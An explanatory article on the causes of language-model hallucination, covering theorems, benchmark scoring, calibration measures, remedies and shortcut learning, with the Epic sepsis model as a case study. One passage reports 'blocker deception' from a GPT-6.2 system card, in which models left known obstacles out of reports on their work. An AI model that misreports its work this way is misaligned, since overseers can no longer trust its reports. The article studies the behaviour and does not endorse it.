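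Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", which would be the same if the sentence began with "He". It therefore can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and will be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. A model that uses the whole sentence easily solves this problem, but a better design can't supply facts missing from the training text, such as the birthday of someone it never mentions.

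### Going beyond the training data

Calibration may force a model to hallucinate, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, all the training data are true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true as well.

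Suppose that a subject has at most 1,000 true statements, and that 100 million plausible statements about it are missing from the corpus. If nothing distinguishes the true ones among them, each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. A model that generates any of these missing statements will generate some false ones with a probability of at least 99.999%. With 99% probability, at least 99.9% of its output from this set will be false.

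A model cannot reliably avoid falsehoods by choosing its guesses cleverly. If it spreads its guesses widely, most of the probability falls on false statements because there are too few true ones. If it bets heavily on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. Within this framework, a model can avoid the problem completely only by never innovating.

Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, their bound shrank as the corpus grew and eventually disappeared, which left open the possibility that enough text would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the size of the corpus, so more data alone can't make a model's innovations true. More data can still help, because a model that has seen more facts may innovate less. If innovation falls from 20% of the output to 5%, hallucination can't exceed 5%.

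The theorem does not imply that every new idea from an AI system is probably false. Its framework defines a fact as something that the source of the training text might contain, so a true statement that could never appear there counts as a hallucination. The theorem also assumes that unseen truths cannot be told apart from unseen falsehoods, but a model can often work out new arithmetic or check a new proof.

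Das and Srivastava tested the connection by training small models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human and AI judges then assessed whether each generated text could be a review. The rate of innovation closely matched the rate of failure. But a text that doesn't read like a review is very different from a false claim about the world, and the models were very simple, so the experiment adds little to the proofs.

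### Validity against breadth

Another group of theorems does not assume probabilities over facts. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game in which an adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates, then reveals the language's strings one by one. The learner must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the language, without being told whether its attempts are right.

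If the list has two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings with an even number of letters, and every example so far has had an even number, the learner can't tell which language the adversary picked. It can still produce a valid string by choosing one of even length, which belongs to both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a cautious strategy like this eventually succeeds for any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that learners in the same position often can't work out which language they are seeing.

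A cautious learner can miss much of the language. If the adversary picked the set of all strings, a learner that produces only strings of even length misses half of it. One odd-length example would identify the right language if there were only two candidates, but with an infinite list the learner may never be sure, and it may restrict itself to sparser and sparser subsets of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity (producing only correct strings) and breadth (producing the full range of them).

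Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, formalized the tension as an impossibility result. The goal is a generator that, as its training data grow, becomes ever more likely to be able to produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. No generator that writes one token at a time, as current language models do, can achieve this when Gold's identification problem is unsolvable for a list of languages, as it is for most interesting lists. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the same tension under every definition of breadth used in earlier papers.

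Those definitions are very strict, since no user needs a chatbot that can produce every valid sentence. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that a generator can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover a positive fraction of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) reports that the best general guarantee is one half, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator produces them.

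Even a generator that meets that guarantee can leave large gaps. The guarantee applies to strings arranged in a single ranking, and a generator may cover half of the ranking while neglecting a whole topic or style. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proved that for some lists of languages, every generator that becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei add that when strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do in the numerical representations inside language models, there may be no single best generator, because good coverage of one possible language can require worse coverage of another.

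Allowing some errors sometimes makes greater breadth possible. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that must cover the language promptly, and finds that occasional hallucination allows breadth that is impossible when every output must be valid. But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) identifies languages for which a higher error rate brings no extra breadth, so developers can't assume that a model that makes more mistakes has greater breadth.

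Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original result shows that a learner can always stop making false statements if it accepts a narrower range of output, so none of this proves that a model must make them. The impossibility of achieving both validity and breadth also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both, for any countable list of possible languages, if it also sees invalid strings labelled as such. They suggest that post-training feedback supplies such labels, since people or programs mark some of the model's answers as wrong. However, real feedback covers only a small sample of possible errors, and the theorem allows the learner unlimited time.

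### Questions designed to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim, arguing that any language model a computer can run will hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompts. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which constructs something that differs from every item on an infinite list.

One can number all possible computer programs, and therefore all possible language models, as well as all possible questions. One can then define the "correct" answer to each question as one that none of the models up to that number gives. The correct answer to question 3, for example, differs from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3. Model 50 is then wrong about question 50 and every question after it. Every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

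The logic is sound, but the argument constructs its "truth" so that the models get it wrong, and this "truth" need not resemble facts about chemistry, law or people's birthdays. The argument also counts any answer other than the designated one as a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that a model can always answer "I don't know", which should not simply count as a wrong answer. Even so, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the result to have "profound practical implications" and recommends managing hallucinations instead of trying to eliminate them.

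Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many, but it gives a wrong answer to fewer than one user in a million.

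For any pattern of questions and any set of correct answers, enough good training data can provably bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The proof uses a simple program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and a large enough training set will contain nearly all the short ones.

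The difficulty is getting enough data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, and Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no other method needs much less data than memorisation. They say their purpose is to rebut the diagonal argument, not to propose a way to build a chatbot. They also assume that every training answer is acceptable and that there is no distribution shift, meaning that users ask the same kinds of questions that appear in the training data.

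Their result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's. A model can learn patternless facts such as birthdays only by memorising them. The missing mass shrinks towards zero as the training text comes to include everything that users ask about, but some remains at any realistic training size. The diagonal argument would apply equally to a model trained on every recorded birthday, so it can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong. The missing mass is a plausible explanation.

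Whether a very small error rate is negligible also depends on how severe the errors are, which these theorems don't account for. Suzuki and colleagues take their standard from information theory, where engineers routinely ignore errors of vanishing probability when they compress data. They accept that the answer may differ in other fields.

### Abstaining and looking things up

"Hallucination is mathematically inevitable" is therefore too strong a summary of this research. Kalai and Vempala warn against that reading in their introduction. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates, because it answers only questions it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict their bound, because such a system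 isn't designed to imitate the distribution of ordinary text and its δ is large.

In the invented town, a model that abstained on the 100 people it had never read about would make no false statements about birthdays. It would also give no answer for 20% of the residents. This is a drawback, but users can see when an answer is missing, whereas they can't tell a made-up date from a correct one just by reading it.

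Looking facts up reduces false statements. If the model can search the town's register of births, it can find birthdays that were missing from its training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training text can help, because a model may not retain all the facts in that text. They see no statistical reason for hallucination when the output should stick to a supplied document, since a program that can compare the two can filter out the mistakes.

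Search doesn't necessarily prevent miscalculations or contradictions of the user's own prompt, and the register may be out of date or lack the person in question. When a search finds nothing, the model can either say so or guess. Post-training strongly influences which it does, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it often pushes models towards guessing, because most of the tests developers try to do well on give no credit for "I don't know".

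## Why models guess when unsure, and how well they report their confidence

Simple arithmetic shows why a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages a model to guess.

### How grading rewards a guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even randomly guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

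Guessing can change how models rank. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80% of the questions on a multiple-choice test with four options. One abstains on the rest and scores 80%. The other picks at random and scores about 85%, so a developer who compares them by accuracy will prefer it, even though it answers about 15% of the questions wrong and the first model gives no wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models do some or all of the grading for four of the ten, so a confident wrong guess can occasionally be marked correct.

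For this reason, they doubt that adding more hallucination tests will solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which developers can remove with a single test because dropping the word barely affects other scores. But abstaining when unsure lowers a model's score on almost every major test, so a few tests that reward it have little influence.

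This argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is. Measuring its strength would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules and comparing their errors, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

Some evidence suggests that models guess when they have a little information. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions. Some were about obscure but real things, such as artworks in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and had more trouble with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves faint traces in the training data, which give a guess some chance of success, while a made-up one leaves none. If they are right, testing models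 only on things that don't exist will make them look more cautious than they are.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can therefore expect

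p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 50% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, t is 0 and wrong answers lose no points, so the model should answer in both cases.

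Some human exams already penalize wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in practice, but that harm varies too much between applications and users for a general test to reflect it. They would accept somewhat arbitrary confidence targets as long as the instructions state them. A stated target lets a model adjust how cautious it is, and testers can vary the target to check whether the model abstains when it should. Without a stated target, no single model will be best for everyone unless it is always right, because some users want more answers and others want fewer mistakes.

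Abstention also makes a model less useful, even if its confidence is accurate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is asked 100 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 96% on 50 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20, and 10% on the last 10.

| Target t | Cost of an error | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong as a share of wrong and abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77 | 23 | 0 | 100% |
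| 0.5 | 1 | 76 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 64 | 6 | 30 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Raising the target from 0 to 0.5 removes nine errors and loses only one correct answer, a trade almost any user would accept. Going from 0.75 to 0.9 removes four more errors but loses 16 correct answers. This could be sensible for questions about drug doses but would make a trivia assistant very annoying.

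Benchmark makers have only partly adopted this kind of scoring. The clearest example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones by the same amount and gives abstentions zero, which is the same as setting t at 0.5. When the company released version 4.0 of its general index of AI capability, it added this test and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks.

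Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also describes the company's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. A model therefore risks losing all credit for good work by adding a doubtful claim. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks, such as the software repair test SWE-bench, to state a range of confidence targets in their instructions, which neither test quite does.

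### Calibration and discrimination

A model can follow a confidence target only if it can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. Researchers can ask it for a percentage with each answer and compare those percentages with whether the answers were correct. Three common measures capture different aspects of this comparison.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

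ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For both ECE and the Brier score, lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

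Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions and get seven right. Model A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE, with bins 10 points wide | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

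Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three mistakes. Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew its pattern of confidence could find every mistake by checking the answers with 95% confidence. Model A scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, although Model B's confidence would be more useful to someone with time to check only three answers.

Model B's problem is also easier to fix than Model A's. With enough past results, a developer can correct Model B's percentages without changing the model, for instance by treating 95% as a probable error. Nothing similar works for Model A, because it gives the same percentage for its right and wrong answers. With a confidence target of 0.75, Model A would abstain on everything and score 0. Model B would answer everything and score 7 − 3 × 3 = −2. After the correction, it would answer only the seven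 questions it gets right and score 7.

### What the current benchmarks measure

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, released in October 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

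The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", but its denominator is unusual:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 12%, so its rate is over 50%. Someone who read the rate as the share of its answers that are false would overestimate that share by a factor of about four.

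Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A low rate is therefore not a sign of knowledge, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Lowering the rate can also lower the net score. The perfectly calibrated model in the invented example above would maximise its net score by answering whenever it was more than 50% sure, which would give it a hallucination rate of 58%, close to Fable 5.2's. It could reduce the rate to 4% by abstaining on half the questions, but its net score would fall from 62 to 46.

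Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models had not got worse. Some of the questions are public, so models may have learned the answers from their training data. This doesn't seem to have affected the results much, because the average difference between public and private scores across 86 models was only 0.2 points.

HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark, tests longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model writes two follow-up questions for each conversation. The tested models must cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge searches the web, reads the sources in full where it can, and checks whether each one exists and supports the claim.

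For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either test. For programming, it is the share of whole responses that contain at least one invented package, import or function call. The average combines these two measures. The results are for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search. Both models have since been superseded.

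| Area | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The judge, itself a language model, makes mistakes too. In a check of just over 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether a source was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. Small differences between models may therefore reflect judging errors, but errors on this scale could not explain a rate of 84%.

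Developers publish their own figures, which are usually much lower. Fortune (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September. Early versions listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, and a version archived a few hours later listed 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates, and then continued to change them. Astra did much better than Sol in both versions, but there was reason to be cautious about relying on the exact rates.

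OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 in November. The safety report published with it, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". In the report's overview, summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Factuality measures that count false statements can miss such omissions. For example, an agent that says it has updated a customer database, without mentioning that 200 records failed to load, may not have written any false sentences.

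A Chinese technology report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026; roughly, "Soaring benchmark scores, disappointing real-world tests"), said that developers who had tried GPT-6.2 found more hallucinations. Complaints in the first hours after a launch are weak evidence about an error rate, since nobody has counted the correct answers.

### How one model can score 5% and 50%

GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% on HalluHard without search, but it did far better in OpenAI's own tests. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI found at least one major error in 5.8% of the model's responses and incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases. Both sets of results could be accurate.

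Much of the difference comes from the questions. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Fan and colleagues chose topics that depend on specialised details. Half of their research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations. They report that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, an older test of well-documented topics. On HalluHard, the rates were 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking and 71.8% for GPT-5.

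The tests also define errors differently. On HalluHard, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites a source that doesn't support it. One model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. LongFact's usual checker uses only short extracts from search results, so it can miss such a mistake or reject a true claim whose evidence is deeper in the document.

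A model's error rate depends on whether the developer counts wrong claims or responses that contain an error. If each of ten claims in a response has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the response has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

The same answers can give an error rate of 5% or 50%, depending on which questions are counted. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and abstains on five. It has answered 5% of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of 5/(5 + 5), or 50%.

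Scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because the company's graders, datasets and policies change. Likewise, Astra's 2% hallucination rate and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 5.8% do not show that errors have fallen by two thirds unless both figures come from the same test.

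### Estimating their own results

Some older chatbots overestimated their scores after doing badly on a task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article by Bittel, describes a study that compared people with four language models. Both groups answered trivia questions, predicted American football results and Academy Award winners, and identified hand-drawn sketches. They estimated their scores before and after each task.

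Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people became more realistic afterwards. Trent Cash, the study's lead author, says that people who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The models, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 sketches out of 20. It identified an average of 0.93, then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

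The researchers collected their data over two years, using successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models, so the overconfidence was not limited to one release. Claude's Sonnet models were generally less overconfident than the others. All of these models are now old, and when Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents in 2026, they found that newer models were better calibrated than older ones.

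These findings are compatible because calibration depends on the task as well as the model. If a model's confidence in each answer were well calibrated, it could add up those percentages to estimate its total score fairly accurately. Gemini's estimate of 14.40 shows that it was far from calibrated on sketches, but is little evidence of how it would have done on other questions. Danny Oppenheimer, another of the study's researchers, expects that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web, answer correctly and be perfectly calibrated. The gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents may also not carry over to a new kind of task, such as reading medical scans.

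A model's calibration can also improve without any improvement in discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model with 70% accuracy switches from reporting 95% confidence in every answer to reporting 70%, its calibration error falls from 0.25 to zero, but users still can't tell which answers to check.

### Training models to report their confidence

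Developers can reward a model during training for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. One way is to ask for a confidence c with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

If the model's true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, so the penalty is smallest when the model reports c = p. A model that is 50% sure has an expected reward of 0.25 if it says so and zero if it claims to be certain.

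Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between the confidence and the outcome, training would encourage a model to overstate its confidence. A model that was 80% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80%, but only 0.20 for reporting 100%.

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward from the formula is p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It also gains by answering when it is very unsure, because even a small p gives a positive expected reward. Someone still has to decide how confident the model must be before a user sees its answer.

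The mathematics guarantees only that a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being correct will get the highest expected reward by reporting that estimate honestly. It doesn't guarantee that the model can make accurate estimates, and a model may learn to do so on the training questions but not on others. A developer also needs the correct answers to calculate the reward, and these are much easier to determine for arithmetic than for legal advice.

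Other forms of post-training have had mixed effects. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that human and AI feedback reduces some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also cite an experiment in which training a model on new facts reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them. Fan and colleagues cite a warning that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

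Training a model to reason before answering reduces hallucination in some cases. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level tested. Fan and colleagues point out that more reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more claims, and so more chances for error.

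### Looking for disagreement between answers

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times. If it is guessing, its answers are likely to differ. DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai, all in different months, so a user who saw all three could tell that it was guessing.

Comparing the exact words would produce false alarms, because "3 July" and "the third of July" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that Kalai and colleagues cite from work by Farquhar and others, therefore groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups:

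semantic entropy = −Σ q × log₂ q

Here q is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree. The three different birthdays given for Kalai each form a group with a third of the answers, so their entropy is about 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three answers. A program could withhold its answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

This method detects inconsistency, so it can miss errors that a model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the correct answer is 1. If nine of the answers had been 2 and one had been 3, the entropy would have been only 0.47 bits, and a user who trusted the majority would have been wrong. Newer models rarely miscount letters, but any model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it every time.

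Answers compared for agreement should come from separate conversations, because a model can be influenced by its own earlier mistakes, and repeating a mistake provides no new evidence. On HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the same conversation.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. If a user asks for one good Scala library and the model suggests five different ones in five attempts, all five may be suitable. The method works best for questions with a single short answer, and it multiplies the compute needed for each response by the number of samples.

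### Giving models something to look up

Web search is the most effective of these remedies on HalluHard, where it roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. It is much better at preventing invented sources than at ensuring that a real source supports the claim. These are the failure rates for research questions, where one claim can fail in both ways.

| Model | Wrong or nonexistent source | Content the source does not support |
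|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a wrong or nonexistent source for about one claim in 16, but over half of its claims still contained something that the source didn't support. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to research papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model may then find the right paper but fill in the details from memory. Better tools for reading documents should reduce this problem.

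Search did not help everywhere. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly in programming, as did GPT-5.2 Thinking's in law.

A user who sees a real paper cited may reasonably assume the claim is correct, but checking it means reading the paper. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check ten responses to the research questions this way, and it took them about ten hours.

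## Why capable models fail on easy, altered or unfamiliar tasks

Several leading models failed a question like counting the coffee mugs in a photograph in a recent Google DeepMind exam, although models from the same companies help mathematicians prove new theorems. Counting the mugs doesn't require any missing fact that a search tool could supply. Errors of this kind can come from what a model learned in training, a change in the conditions it works under, or chance variation between answers.

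### Shortcuts and arbitrary choices

Shortcut learning happens when a model gets the right answers by using a rule that works in the training data but isn't the one its developers wanted. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer well in the training photographs. In real use, the program would help make that judgment, so the lesions would not yet be marked.

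Ordinary testing can't expose this shortcut, because developers usually test a model on a random share of their data held out of training, and those photographs contain ink too. A model that relies on the ink may even score higher than one that uses only the lesion, because the doctor who drew the marks may have known things that the photograph doesn't show.

In the ink example, the data favour the wrong rule, but D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with data that don't favour either rule. Suppose that every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A model that recognises the animals and a model that recognises the ground will get identical scores in training and testing, but they will give different answers for a cow on a beach. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave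 differently elsewhere. Which one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters.

To measure this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs 50 times, changing only the seed. They did the same 30 times with the final training stage of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on badly degraded versions. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which show how much the copies' results varied.

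| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |

Average accuracy fell because of distribution shift, since the degraded images differ from those in training. The growing differences between copies are a sign of underspecification. The 50 ResNet copies were nearly interchangeable on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 24.5%, and one equally far below it about 15%. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the degraded ones.

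The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of the model and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital using the new camera could not tell from the standard test whether it had one of the better or worse versions.

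Even a model's reliance on a stereotype can depend on the random seed used in training. In a test of BERT, an early language model, copies trained with different seeds all judged sentence similarity about equally well. But the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These systems are old, and most had a single narrow task. Current models learn from far more varied data, so fewer situations are completely new to them. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its copies still diverged, which suggests that more data helps but doesn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each behaviour the application needs, since a good average score doesn't guarantee any of them.

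### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US health software company, released a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning it would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random one without sepsis only 63% of the time. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

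The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. An accuracy figure alone would have hidden these problems, because a program that never raised an alert would have been right for about 93% of the stays.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the discrepancy to how Epic had defined its target. Epic's developers used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that target by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help them. The Michigan team instead used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and he didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

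*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Like ink around a skin lesion, an antibiotic order would reveal what a doctor already thinks. Later checks elsewhere were no better. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

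Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. This is a real improvement, but all four systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

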